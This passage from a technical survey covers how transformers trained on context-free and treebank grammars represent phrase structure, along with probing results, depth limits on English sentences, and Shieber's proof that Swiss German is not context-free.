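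Klein and Manning split the symbols further by hand. For example, they marked possessive noun phrases and divided the tag IN, which the treebank uses for "of", "if" and "that", into six. Without a split like this, their parser treated "works" in "to see if advertising works" as a noun. Once the grammar distinguished "if" from ordinary prepositions, the parser correctly parsed "advertising works" as a clause. The table gives their F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on a development set.

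| Grammar | Symbols, including intermediate ones | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain treebank grammar | 9,657 | 72.6 |
| With parent annotation | 14,666 | 76.8 |
| With selective parent annotation and long rules broken up | 7,619 | 77.8 |
| With all the hand-made splits as well | 15,276 | 87.0 |

The final grammar scored 86.4 on the test set.

A third repair is to label each phrase with its head, the word that largely determines how the phrase behaves. *Head-Driven Statistical Models for Natural Language Parsing* (Collins, 2003) makes nearly every choice in the tree depend on head words. McCallum's slides show why this helps by listing, for each of four verbs, the percentage of its verb phrases that take each form.

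| What follows the verb | come | take | think | want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Noun phrase | 1.1 | 32.1 | 0.2 | 13.9 |
| Prepositional phrase | 34.5 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| Clause labelled SBAR ("think that it works") | 6.6 | 0.3 | 73.0 | 0.2 |
| Clause labelled S ("want to leave") | 2.2 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 70.8 |

The best parsers of 2017 scored above 90, according to the course notes *Statistical Parsing* (2017). It is less clear how much of the improvement came from using probabilities for word pairs. Klein and Manning cite a 2001 experiment in which Gildea removed these probabilities from a good parser and lost at most 0.5%. They attribute the small loss to scarce data, since "stocks stabilized" occurs only once in the treebank's million words and "stocks skyrocketed" never occurs.

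All of these repaired grammars are still context-free. They account for context by adding symbols, so dynamic programming still works, but with a much larger table. The extra symbols also change what we should expect to find inside a language model. On cfg3, a network that stores one of three symbols at the end of a phrase has stored everything about the phrase that the rest of the string can depend on. In English, a useful summary of a phrase also includes its head and several other features. A probe that recovers only the label "noun phrase" would find part of that summary, and the rest might be stored elsewhere.

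### Is English the easier case?

Allen-Zhu and Li considered a Penn Treebank grammar too easy for their main experiments. After they dropped its rare rules, the grammar had 156 rules and 44 symbols, 30 of which were terminals. The table compares this grammar with cfg3f.

| | Penn Treebank grammar | cfg3f |
|---|---|---|
| Terminals | 30 part-of-speech tags | 3 tokens |
| Typical string length | 28 | about 250 |
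| Entropy of a string | about 60 bits | about 268 bits |
| Small networks | 95% of strings grammatical with 135,000 parameters, 99% with 1.3 million | Failed to learn the grammar |

Entropy measures how many binary choices it takes, on average, to specify a string. Most of the difference in entropy between the two grammars comes from string length. The treebank grammar has about 2.1 bits per token and cfg3f about 1.1, so the next treebank tag is harder to guess than the next cfg3f token.

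The 135,000-parameter network had only two layers, so it had little room for the many steps of a parsing algorithm. This supports Allen-Zhu and Li's decision to look for such an algorithm in networks trained on harder grammars. It doesn't show that English is easy to parse, for two reasons.

The first is that the networks were given part-of-speech tags instead of words. Each "saw" was already marked as a noun or a verb, and the "advertising works" error cannot occur when "works" is already tagged as a verb. Allen-Zhu and Li reply that a vocabulary adds no difficulty, but their evidence comes from a few hundred interchangeable tokens, as discussed in the section on word frequencies.

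The second is that the accuracy score measures only whether a string is grammatical. In Allen-Zhu and Li's example of a local cue, an adverb followed by an adjective must form an adjective phrase. No such cue determines where a prepositional phrase attaches, since the same tags occur with either tree almost equally often. Johnson's parser had the correct tags and a fuller set of rules, yet it missed 30% of the phrases. On cfg3, a parser that knows the rules can nearly always recover the one correct tree. English tags are therefore easier to generate than cfg3 strings but harder to parse correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li report no probes of the networks trained on the treebank grammar, so these experiments don't show how those networks represent phrases.

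### A transformer built to run inside-outside

Zhao and colleagues studied a treebank grammar that does include words. Their construction for running the inside-outside algorithm, introduced in the first section, uses the vector at each position to store the inside probabilities of all the spans that start or end there. Each layer handles spans of a single length. The first half of the layers computes the inside probabilities, starting with pairs of words, and the second half computes the outside probabilities, starting with the longest spans.

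The toy sentence "astronomers saw stars with ears" shows how one layer works. To find the inside probability of a VP over words 2 to 5, the vector at "saw" attends to the vector at "ears". The first vector holds the V over "saw" and the VP over "saw stars". The second holds the NP over "stars with ears" and the PP over "with ears". Between them they contain both ways of splitting the phrase. The attention score multiplies matching entries by the rule probabilities and adds the results:

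0.7 × 1.0 × 0.01296 + 0.3 × 0.126 × 0.18 = 0.015876

The attention score here is itself the answer, the same number as in the parsing table. In an ordinary transformer, the score only determines how much information to copy. The construction also replaces softmax, the usual function for turning scores into weights, with one that sets negative scores to zero.

A version that also uses relative positions needs only one attention head per nonterminal, as mentioned earlier. For sentences of up to L words and a grammar with N nonterminals, this version has 2L−1 layers and vectors of 2NL+1 numbers. With the treebank grammar's 1,600 nonterminals, a 25-word sentence requires 49 layers and vectors of about 80,000 numbers, compared with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers in BERT.

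Zhao and colleagues reduced the size in two steps. First, they kept only the most frequent phrase types and 45 word classes. Then, because the probabilities of different phrase types are correlated, they replaced the separate probabilities with a smaller number of weighted sums. In the table, F1 measures how well the algorithm parses real treebank sentences, ignoring labels. Perplexity measures how well it predicts a hidden word in sentences generated from the grammar. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

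| Phrase types kept | Heads per layer | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,600 | 78.8 | 50.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 75.4 | 54.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 71.9 | 55.2 |
| 20, stored as 15 sums | 15 | 71.3 | 55.5 |
| 20, stored as 10 sums | 10 | 65.3 | 57.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 60.3 | 59.6 |

A parser that always branches to the right scores below 40. A transformer of nearly ordinary width, with 15 heads and vectors of 1,275 numbers, can therefore parse English moderately well, but it needs 51 layers for a 25-word sentence.

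The table also shows that a masked model gains little from accurate parsing. Using ten phrase types instead of all of them lowers F1 by 18 points but raises the average loss by only 0.16 nats per word. Training on such text therefore only weakly rewards a network for getting the details of the tree right.

### What trained networks store

Zhao and colleagues also generated ten million sentences from the treebank grammar and used them to train versions of RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT, with different numbers of layers and heads. The sentences have realistic syntax and vocabulary but little coherent meaning.

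One probe took as input each word's vector and the vector of a marker at the edge of the sentence. It predicted how the height of the tree changes from one pair of neighbouring words to the next, which is enough to build an unlabelled tree. On new sentences from the grammar, a linear probe of the 12-layer network reached an F1 of 71.3. The exact inside-outside algorithm reached 81.6, and no higher because many of the sentences are ambiguous even to a parser with the true probabilities. The same probe scored below 41 on the network's input vectors, which contain no context. A probe trained only on generated sentences scored 64.3 on real ones, although both it and the network had been trained on sentences without coherent meaning.

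This result shows that structure can also be decoded for a grammar with a realistic vocabulary and real ambiguity, though less accurately than for cfg3. But much of the score may come from short phrases. Most spans in a tree are short, and a small neural network that saw only the input vectors of three adjacent words reached 62.7. A linear probe on a one-layer RoBERTa reached 63.2. In the deeper networks, accuracy levelled off at layer three or four, far earlier than one would expect from the construction.

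A second probe tested the connection with the inside-outside algorithm more directly. It took the vectors at the two ends of a span and predicted the algorithm's probability that the span is a phrase. This target also works for sentences with several parses. The table gives the correlation between the probe's predictions and the algorithm's values on treebank sentences. The control columns show how well the same kind of probe learned random numbers assigned to pairs of words.

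| Span length | Linear probe | Linear control | Neural probe | Neural control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The networks clearly store which spans of two or three words are probable phrases, but it is uncertain whether they do so for long spans, where dynamic programming would matter most. For ten-word spans, the linear probe did worse than its control, and the neural probe did only slightly better. The probes were also much worse at ranking spans than at predicting their probabilities, since most spans have probabilities near zero and the correlation depends mainly on the few likely ones.

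The attention patterns fit the construction only loosely. Some heads in the first layer attended to tokens fewer than three positions away on average, and some in later layers to tokens more than twelve away. But heads in the same layer covered different distances, while the construction handles one span length per layer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may use a mechanism very different from the inside-outside algorithm that happens to contain the same probabilities.

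### A grammar with 2.5 million rules

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, brought the approach closer to natural text, starting with 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from a collection of books. They split symbols with a program rather than by hand. The program repeatedly splits each symbol in two, re-estimates the probabilities, and merges any pair whose separation hardly improves the fit. Five rounds increased the number of nonterminals from 96 to 718. The resulting grammar has a vocabulary of 54,497 words and 2.5 million rules, most of which produce a single word.

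A grammar with split symbols generates text that resembles the original in some respects. Word frequencies follow nearly the same Zipfian curve, although rare words are more regular than in real text. Sentences tend to be shorter. Short word sequences match the original better than those from an unsplit grammar do, but not as well as one half of the original matches the other. An unsplit grammar can record that "dog" is a noun and "bark" a verb, but not that dogs bark more often than cats. Splitting symbols recovers only some of this information.

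Because the grammar's probabilities are exact, Jumelet and Zuidema could calculate the lowest perplexity any network can reach. They trained small transformers, with eight layers and 10 to 16 million parameters, on 7.5 million generated sentences. They also trained two on the 500,000 original sentences.

| Training text | Task | Best network | Perplexity | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Masked word | DeBERTa | 71.1 | 63.9 |
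| Generated | Next word | GPT-2 | 192.8 | 183.1 |
| Original | Masked word | DeBERTa | 41.1 | Unknown |
| Original | Next word | GPT-2 | 115.0 | Unknown |

On generated text, the masked network ended 11% above the optimum and the next-word network 5% above it. Masked networks stopped improving at about 500,000 training sentences, while next-word networks learned more slowly but kept improving. This resembles the encoder disadvantage on cfg3, although the sentences here had at most 25 words. However, the comparison measures only predictions, so it does not show that the masked networks were missing the top of the tree. The next-word optimum is also less certain, because the researchers computed it on only 1,100 words due to slow software.

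Jumelet and Zuidema then probed DeBERTa for the part of speech of each word. They tested the probe on words it had not been trained on, so it could not just memorise each word's usual class. It reached about 90% accuracy, and the information was available from around the third layer to the last. In BERT, by contrast, this information fades in the upper layers, which seem to hold more of the sentence's meaning. Jumelet and Zuidema attribute the difference to the generated text, where syntax provides more of the useful clues. If they are right, the layer where a syntactic property is easiest to read will not carry over from grammar-trained networks to language models.

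The probe did worse on words where the network's predictions were further from the true probabilities (correlation −0.51). Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that a competent model must represent parts of speech. The correlation alone cannot establish this, because an unusual word or context could make both the prediction and the probe fail. Jumelet and Zuidema did not probe for larger phrases.

With a fifteenth of the training data, GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 115.0 on the original sentences. That is lower than a perfect model could achieve on the generated text, a difference of about 0.47 nats per word. The real sentences therefore contain a good deal of predictable structure that 2.5 million context-free rules did not capture. Some of it must be associations between words, such as "dogs" and "bark", but Jumelet and Zuidema did not determine which other cues were missing from the grammar. A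 network trained on the generated text cannot learn these cues, while one trained on real text can use them in addition to phrase structure or instead of it.

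## Shallow nesting and irregular tree shapes

Every token of a cfg3 string lies exactly six steps below the root, whereas the last words of an English sentence are often much further from the root of its parse tree than the first. English sentences are also far shorter than cfg3 strings, and writers seldom place one clause in the middle of another. Comparing the two is difficult because researchers use "depth" for at least four different quantities.

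### Four quantities called depth

Here are two sentences about the same events:

- The dog chased the cat that killed the rat that ate the malt.
- The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt.

The dog sentence is right-branching because each new clause comes at the end of the one before. The rat sentence is centre-embedded because the clause about the dog interrupts the clause about the cat, which interrupts the main clause. If we draw both as binary trees in which each relative clause joins its noun before "the" does, the four quantities are as follows.

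| | Right-branching | Centre-embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 13 | 11 |
| Height of the tree | 11 | 8 |
| Levels of clause embedding | 2 | 2 |
| Degree of centre-embedding | 0 | 2 |
| Unfinished phrases in a left-corner parser's memory | 1 | 3 |

A tree's height is the number of branchings between the root and the word furthest from it. By this measure, the easy sentence is deeper than the hard one. Clause embedding depth is the number of levels of clauses nested inside other clauses, wherever they appear in the sentence.

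*Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* (Noji, 2016) formally defines the degree of centre-embedding. Along a path down from the root, the degree goes up by one each time the path takes one or more right-hand branches and then turns left into a phrase of at least two words. In the rat sentence, one path turns left into "the cat the dog chased" and later into "the dog".

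A left-corner parser reads from left to right. Once it has the first part of a phrase, it assumes that the phrase exists and waits for the rest. Below, NP/RC means a noun phrase that still lacks its relative clause, and NOM stands for a noun together with any relative clause.

| Word read | Unfinished phrases in memory |
|---|---|
| the | NP/NOM |
| rat | NP/RC |
| the | NP/RC, NP/NOM |
| cat | NP/RC, NP/RC |
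| the | NP/RC, NP/RC, NP/NOM |
| dog | NP/RC, NP/V |
| chased | NP/V |
| killed | S/VP |
| ate | S/NP |
| the | S/NOM |
| malt | none (the sentence is complete) |

On the right-branching sentence, the parser never holds more than one unfinished phrase. After "the dog chased" it holds S/NP, and each later word only changes what is missing. Adding more clauses about the malt would make the tree taller, but the parser would still hold only one unfinished phrase. Noji proves that the number it must hold is always the degree of centre-embedding plus one.

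Both numbers depend on how linguists draw the tree. If the relative clause attached to the whole phrase "the cat" rather than "cat", the right-branching sentence would need two unfinished phrases. The two-word minimum also affects the measured depth. By Noji's definition, "the reporter who Mary met ignored the president" has no centre-embedding, but replacing "Mary" with "the senator" gives it one degree. A depth of two in a treebank may therefore reflect only a short noun phrase in an ordinary position.

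### How deep real sentences go

*Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses* (Karlsson, 2007) analysed 119 genuine examples of multiple centre-embedding from seven European languages. The maximum in writing was three degrees, and multiple centre-embedding was practically absent from speech. Sentences like the one about the rat, with one object relative clause inside another, did not occur. A language model tested on such a sentence therefore has hardly any examples of the construction in its training text, apart from those made up by linguists.

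Embedding at the end of a clause goes deeper, but quickly becomes rare. According to *Multiple final embedding of clauses*, each additional level is about one-seventh as frequent as the one before, down to the fourth or fifth. In *On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings*, Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues (2019) looked for a limit in much larger collections of Wikipedia and news text in 17 languages and found no sharp cutoff between 1 and 20 levels. Deeper clauses were shorter, but sentences with many clauses were no shallower than a random arrangement of the same clauses would be. This does not contradict Karlsson, because Blasi and colleagues counted embedded clauses in any position. Some of their deepest cases are errors, such as tables that the automatic parser treated as sentences.

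Measurements of parser memory come closest to what a network would have to store. In *Broad-Coverage Parsing Using Human-Like Memory Constraints*, Schuler, AbdelRahman and colleagues (2010) asked whether people could parse with a short-term memory of three or four items. They ran a variant of left-corner parsing over the correct trees of telephone conversations and of *Wall Street Journal* articles without punctuation. The table gives the percentage of sentences that fit within each memory limit.

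| Unfinished phrases allowed | Conversations (92,328 sentences) | Newspaper (39,883 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 92.1 | 65.1 |
| 3 | 99.5 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 99.99 | 99.96 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

The conversations look especially shallow partly because nearly 30% of the sentences are a single word. One of the 13 sentences that needed five items begins "So if there's no one else around" and continues with what the speaker would turn on to listen to. Nobody would find this sentence hard to understand. Schuler and colleagues conclude that memory alone does not explain why readers fail to understand some centre-embedded sentences, and suggest that the difficult ones are also very improbable constructions.

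Noji found similar limits across 19 treebanks. The parser needed to hold at most three unfinished phrases in memory for 97.8% of the English sentences, and for more than 90% of the sentences in every other language once the Arabic treebank, which joins whole paragraphs into single trees, had been divided into sentences. To test whether this held only for natural, grammatical sentences, Noji shuffled the words at random while preserving which word depended on which. The results showed that natural word order keeps the memory load down. With the original order, the parser held no more than three items at over 98% of steps in nearly every language, but after shuffling, this fell below 90% in many languages, including English.

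All these figures rely on trees drawn by linguists, or on parsers trained to imitate those trees. Jin, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2018), in *Depth-bounding is effective*, avoided this by having a program learn a PCFG from newspaper sentences of up to 20 words, without any trees. In 20 runs they set no limit on depth, so a 20-word sentence could reach a depth of ten, since each new level takes at least two words. The initial random grammars mostly produced parses of depth two or three, with a noticeable share at other depths. By the end of training, most parses had a depth of two. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the limit is in the language and not just in the annotators' habits. Imposing a limit of two from the start also made the parses significantly more accurate, apparently because it ruled out many bad grammars.

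### Short trees over long strings

Unlike English, the cfg3 grammars combine short trees with long strings. A cfg3 tree has a height of six, less than that of the 13-word sentence about the dog. But the trees branch so evenly that half of the strings from cfg3f have more than 247 tokens, and one in twenty has more than 364. The English sentences in Noji's treebank average 25 words.

The cfg3 strings would nevertheless be harder for a left-corner parser. Even if every rule produced a pair, the parser would need to hold three unfinished phrases at once, because a full binary tree of height six contains a path that turns right, left, right and left again. Rules with three symbols add more, since the middle symbol always has material on both sides. A phrase in the middle of a triple at every level brings the total to six. Every cfg3 string therefore requires at least as much memory as the minimum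 for the deepest few per cent of telephone sentences, and continues to require it for hundreds of tokens.

The even branching also keeps phrase lengths within narrow limits. A phrase has two or three tokens at level 6, four to nine at level 5, and eight to 27 at level 4. A network can therefore roughly locate the end of the previous level-5 phrase by looking about six tokens back. In English, it is much harder to infer a phrase's type from its length. The subject of "chased" in the dog sentence has two words, while the subject of "ate" in the rat sentence has eight.

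### Attention that ignores the words

Allen-Zhu and Li used two control models to measure how well a network can do when its attention depends only on distance. One is the "distance only" network from the section on word frequencies, which learns how much attention to give each distance. The other uses fixed attention weights. Each layer has eight heads, and head number h always takes a plain average over the previous 2^h − 1 tokens, so the windows cover 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127 and 255 tokens. Any calculation that depends on the tokens has to happen after the averaging, in the part of the layer that processes each position separately.

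A network can combine averages over fixed windows to recover the sum over part of a window. For example, seven times the seven-token average minus three times the average of the last three tokens is the sum for the four tokens before them. With windows of several sizes and twelve layers, a network can isolate stretches about as long as a phrase at each level.

The table shows how far each network's next-token probabilities diverge from the true ones, in hundred-thousandths per token. Lower is better, and the grammars are ordered from easiest to hardest.

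| Grammar | GPT, absolute positions | GPT, relative attention | Distance only | Uniform windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cfg3b | 8 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| cfg3i | 24 | 14 | 15 | 21 |
| cfg3h | 78 | 23 | 27 | 36 |
| cfg3g | 450 | 34 | 58 | 69 |
| cfg3f | 455 | 43 | 93 | 112 |

On the easiest grammar, the network with uniform windows came closest to the true probabilities. On the hardest grammar, it was more than twice as far from them as the network with relative attention, but still four times closer than the original GPT, which can attend to any token. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the uniform network's vectors have 1,024 numbers instead of 768.

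The probes worked just as well on the control networks. On cfg3f, they recovered level-4 symbols with 95.8% accuracy from the uniform network and 94.8% from the one with relative attention. At level 2, accuracy was 93.5% for both. So structure can be decodable without boundary attention or any other selection of what to attend to.

Attention that ignores the tokens is nearly enough for transformers trained on CFGs, but this finding does not carry over to natural language. Allen-Zhu and Li remark that it "should not be surprising" that both control networks perform much worse than the others when trained on real text. They report no figures, and say they built these networks only to find out how much attention by position could achieve on CFGs.

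Irregular tree shapes probably explain only part of the gap. Text also contains names that recur after hundreds of words and pairs of related words at unpredictable distances, which a network can find only by looking at the words. Vocabulary size alone does not explain the gap, because the distance-only network performed well with 300 tokens when they fell into three separate classes of interchangeable tokens. Training these control networks on a grammar with English tree shapes and cfg3's three tokens would separate the two causes, but nobody has done this yet.

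If the tree's shape makes position informative, attention in any network trained on cfg3 should strongly favor certain distances. Allen-Zhu and Li had to subtract this preference before boundary attention became visible. In a language model, attention should depend less on distance and more on the words. Applying the same subtraction to natural text would also remove less of the competing signal, because phrase ends do not lie at typical distances and many of the remaining links have nothing to do with phrases.

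### Transformers for trees of limited height

Limited depth also makes it easier to prove what transformers can do. Nested brackets are the simplest case. With k types of bracket and at most m open at a time, a device only needs to store the types of the open brackets, which takes about m·log₂ k bits however long the string is. With two types and at most four open at a time, there are 31 possible lists of open brackets, so five bits are enough. The two-layer transformer with uniform attention that Wen and colleagues described relies on such a depth limit.

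*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends this line of work to grammars more like cfg3. These grammars have d levels of rules, with at most M rules at each level, and no symbol can contain itself. All leaves lie at the same depth, though shorter branches can be padded with dummy symbols. The theorem states that, for these grammars, a transformer can predict which tokens may come next while giving forbidden tokens as little probability as desired.

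The construction has d transformer blocks, one for each level of the tree. Each block has a separate attention head for every possible tree shape. The shape determines the positions of the parts of each phrase, so the head can collect them by position alone. A lookup table in the same block then finds the symbol that these parts form and writes it into a section of the vector reserved for that shape and level. The next block does the same one level up. After the last block, 5d + 7 further layers without attention compute which tokens can come next.

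The number of layers therefore grows with the height of the tree. In Zhao and colleagues' construction, it grew with the length of the sentence, which can be exponentially larger than the height. A finite-state machine for the same language might need on the order of N^d states, where N is the number of nonterminals.

The price is the number of tree shapes, because both the heads and the width of the vectors grow in proportion to it. If every symbol can become a pair or a triple, the number of shapes s(k) with k levels of rules follows from the number with one level fewer:

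s(k) = s(k−1)² + s(k−1)³, with s(1) = 2

Two levels allow 12 tree shapes, and three allow 1,872, the number in Parley's experiment with varying trees. Four levels allow about 6.6 billion, and six allow about 10⁸⁸. The cfg3 grammars have six levels of rules. Some of their symbols produce only triples, which lowers the total, but there are still far too many shapes to fit in a network with 12 heads per layer.

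The theorem also requires all the rules for a symbol to have the same length, but in cfg3 the symbol 19 can become either 18 16 18 or 17 18. An experimenter could rewrite the grammar with separate symbols for pairs and triples, but this would add rules. Nandakumar and colleagues present their construction as a theoretical framework for Allen-Zhu and Li's results, but as it stands it does not explain how a network of ordinary size learns cfg3. They acknowledge that it gives no tight bounds for the Penn Treebank, again because of the number of tree shapes.

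They defend the limit on height by pointing out that human working memory rarely permits deep recursive nesting. That is true of centre-embedding, but the theorem limits the height of the whole tree. A right-branching sentence puts almost no load on memory, yet its tree grows taller with nearly every word. A transformer with one block per level would need 11 blocks for the sentence about the dog, and more for a typical right-branching newspaper sentence. A construction whose size depended on the memory a parser needs would be much more useful for English.

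### Does shallow nesting make dynamic programming unnecessary?

The treebank figures are a possible reason not to expect dynamic programming in language models. If a reader never needs to hold more than four or five unfinished phrases at once, a network could carry these from word to word and would not need a table of spans. There is some practical support for this from van Schijndel, Exley and Schuler (2013), who built a left-corner parser with a shallow memory that parsed newspaper text as accurately as a state-of-the-art parser of the time.

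A memory limit applies to each analysis separately, so it does not restrict how many analyses a sentence can have. Schuler and colleagues make this distinction explicitly. Their model stores up to four unfinished phrases for each hypothesis about the sentence and maintains a probability distribution over competing hypotheses.

Saving memory can create ambiguity. Suppose a sentence begins "strong demand for new york city". The parser saves memory by treating "new york city" as the end of the phrase, which is correct if the next word is "is". If the next word is "bonds", the demand is for bonds, and the parser should have kept "new york city" available as a modifier. It therefore has to consider both possibilities from the word "new" until a later word shows which is correct. A parser with unlimited memory could delay the decision.

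The prepositional phrases that Church and Patil counted provide a harder test. When a noun phrase without determiners, such as "products of products of products", starts a sentence and contains n prepositional phrases, 2^(n−1) of its parses need only one unfinished phrase at a time, and (3^(n−1) + 1)/2 need at most two.

| Prepositional phrases | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parses | 5 | 42 | 429 | 4,862 |
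| At most two unfinished phrases | 5 | 41 | 365 | 3,281 |
| At most one unfinished phrase | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

With a nesting limit of two, which is stricter than the treebanks suggest, two thirds of the parses remain even with nine phrases. With a limit of one, the number of parses still doubles with each added phrase. Sentences can therefore be extremely ambiguous even when their trees are shallow, and a network has to add up the alternatives without listing them to get the correct probabilities.

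A parser with limited memory can fill its table from left to right, storing one probability for each possible state of its memory instead of results for spans. This is also dynamic programming. Its running time grows linearly with sentence length, but the table grows exponentially with the depth allowed. An unfinished phrase such as NP/RC is a pair of symbols, so a grammar with 15 symbols has 225 possibilities for each place in memory. Two places allow about 50,000 combinations, and four allow about 2.6 billion.

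Jin and colleagues ran into this problem with their earlier system, in *Unsupervised Grammar Induction with Depth-bounded PCFG* (2018), which used a left-to-right table and became impractical at greater depths. In their later system, they returned to the inside algorithm, which fills a table of spans in time cubic in sentence length, and built the depth limit into the grammar by giving each symbol a version for each depth. For their sentences of up to 20 words, the table of spans took less computation than the left-to-right table, even though the trees were shallow.

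A language model doesn't have to fill in all of either table. It could keep only the few most probable analyses, and the words of an English sentence usually make most of the others improbable. The case for a full table of spans is therefore weaker for English, more because words resolve ambiguity well than because nesting is shallow.

The two methods would also store different information inside a network. A table of spans holds completed phrases, which the cfg3 probes tested for at phrase ends, while a left-corner parser holds unfinished phrases at every word. If a language model parsed the second way, a probe at "cat" in "the rat the cat the dog chased" should be able to detect two noun phrases that both still lack a relative clause, several words before either ends.

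## Constructions that context-free grammars cannot describe

When clauses nest, a parser can always finish its most recent unfinished phrase first. In "the rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", the last noun before the verbs, "dog", goes with the first verb, "chased". In some Dutch and Swiss German clauses, the first noun goes with the first verb, the second noun with the second verb, and so on. Lines drawn from these nouns to their verbs would cross, and linguists call the links cross-serial dependencies. They are the standard evidence that some natural languages are not context-free.

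### Strings and structures

The weak generative capacity of a type of grammar is the range of languages it can generate, where a language is a set of strings. Its strong generative capacity is the range of structures it can assign to those strings. For example, the rules S → n S v and S → n v generate any number of nouns followed by the same number of verbs. Their trees pair the first noun with the last verb. If speakers pair the first noun with the first verb, the grammar generates the right strings but assigns them the wrong structures.

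Strong capacity matters more for claims about how a network parses, because those are claims about structures. Two networks could define the same probability distribution over strings even if one paired nouns and verbs in nested order and the other in crossing order. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to examine their internals or test them with questions about who did what.

### Shieber's proof

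By the early 1980s, linguists had published several arguments that CFGs cannot generate all the strings of some natural language, and Gerald Gazdar and Geoffrey Pullum had found a flaw in each of them. Shieber (1985), in *Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language*, then gave a proof based on Swiss German subordinate clauses. This one follows "Jan säit das" ("Jan says that") and means "we helped Hans paint the house":

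| mer | em Hans | es huus | hälfed | aastriiche |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| we | Hans (dative) | the house (accusative) | helped | paint |

Each verb determines the case of its object. "Hälfed" ("help") requires a dative, while "aastriiche" ("paint") and "lönd" ("let") require an accusative. Speakers therefore use the accusative "de Hans" in "we let Hans paint the house" and reject the dative "em Hans". With three verbs, the sentence is grammatical only if all three objects have the correct case, as in "Mer d'chind em Hans es huus lönd hälfe aastriiche" ("we let the children help Hans paint the house").

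The proof relies on four facts about the language. All the nouns in such a clause can come before all the verbs. The accusative nouns can come before the dative ones, with their verbs in the same order. The number of nouns in each case must match the number of verbs that require that case. The grammar sets no limit on the number of these nouns and verbs.

Shieber first replaces phrases with letters:

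d'chind → a, em Hans → b, laa ("let") → c, hälfe → d

The fixed words around them also get letters, left out here. The next step is to keep only the strings in which any number of a's comes first, then any number of b's, then c's, then d's. These orders form a regular language, meaning one that a finite-state machine can recognise. Because the cases have to match, the strings that remain are

aᵐ bⁿ cᵐ dⁿ

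Both steps turn a context-free language into another context-free language. The replacement only changes the terminals in the rules. To intersect with a regular language, one can split each nonterminal into versions that record the machine's state at the start and end of the phrase. So if Swiss German were context-free, this pattern would be too.

No CFG generates exactly the strings of the form aᵐ bⁿ cᵐ dⁿ, because a CFG has a fixed number of nonterminals. In a long enough string, some branch of the tree must contain the same nonterminal twice, one above the other. The rules that lead from the upper one to the lower one can apply again any number of times, and each repetition adds the same tokens on either side of the lower phrase. One can always choose the pair so that the upper phrase has at most p tokens, where p depends only on the grammar. In the string aᵖ bᵖ cᵖ dᵖ, a phrase that short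 cannot contain both a's and c's, since all the b's lie between them, and it cannot contain both b's and d's, since all the c's do. A repetition therefore adds a's without c's, b's without d's, or the reverse, and the grammar generates a string that breaks the pattern. This argument does not rule out the nested pattern aᵐ bⁿ cⁿ dᵐ, because the b's and c's are adjacent and a repetition can add equal numbers of both.

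### Dutch and other cases

Dutch has the same crossing structure without the case marking. Yadav, Frank and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting processing complexity of nested and cross-serial dependencies*, compare it with German, which nests. Both sentences mean "Hans has seen Peter help the children swim":

| | Sentence | Word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | Hans heeft Peter de kinderen zien helpen zwemmen | Hans has Peter the children seen help swim |
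| German | Hans hat Peter den Kindern schwimmen helfen sehen | Hans has Peter the children swim help seen |

In Dutch, almost any rearrangement of the nouns or the verbs gives another grammatical sentence with a different meaning. Kallmeyer and Bladier (2018) point out in *Parsing Beyond CFG* that the crossing is therefore not visible in the strings, which are roughly k nouns followed by k verbs. The nested rules given earlier generate that pattern. Joan Bresnan and others argued in 1982 that the structures of Dutch are not context-free, but their argument works only if one accepts their trees. Shieber's argument requires no assumptions about trees or meaning.

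Other proposed cases include Bambara, a language of Mali in which some words contain two copies of the same noun, and Tagalog, which also has cross-serial dependencies. Another is the use of "respectively" in English sentences such as "Jake, Jock and Jack married June, Joan and Jane, respectively". The usual reply is that the pairing belongs to the meaning, so a list with one name too few is a factual error rather than a grammatical one.

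### Objections to the proof

The same reply does not work for Swiss German, because case there does not seem to be a matter of meaning. Shieber's speakers found the mismatched clauses ungrammatical rather than strange in meaning, and the verbs that take a dative do not differ consistently in meaning from those that take an accusative. The judgments came from interviews with four speakers of the Zürich dialect about 62 clauses. The speakers agreed on the vast majority, although Shieber concedes that this was not a controlled experiment.

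Swiss German also allows other word orders, so the crossing pattern alone does not prove that the language is not context-free. A context-free language can contain a subset that is not context-free. For example, the language of any number of a's, then b's, then c's, then d's is regular, yet it includes every string of the crossing pattern. The intersection step addresses this by removing the other orders before the final comparison.

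A harder objection is that real clauses have only a few verbs. Speakers' judgments become less certain much beyond three levels of embedding, and a CFG could list all the cases if the number of levels had any fixed limit, even a hundred. Shieber answers that the same reasoning would make every natural language finite. *Multilinear Grammar* (2016) still accepts the limit, and argues that meaning and use constrain how nouns pair with verbs, so a more powerful syntax is not needed.

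The limit matters more for neural networks than for linguistic theory. A transformer only sees strings of limited length, and the cfg3 languages are finite too, so the proof does not restrict what a network can learn from ordinary sentences. But even in a sentence with two verbs, a network that represents who helped and who painted has to represent crossing links.

### Mildly context-sensitive grammars

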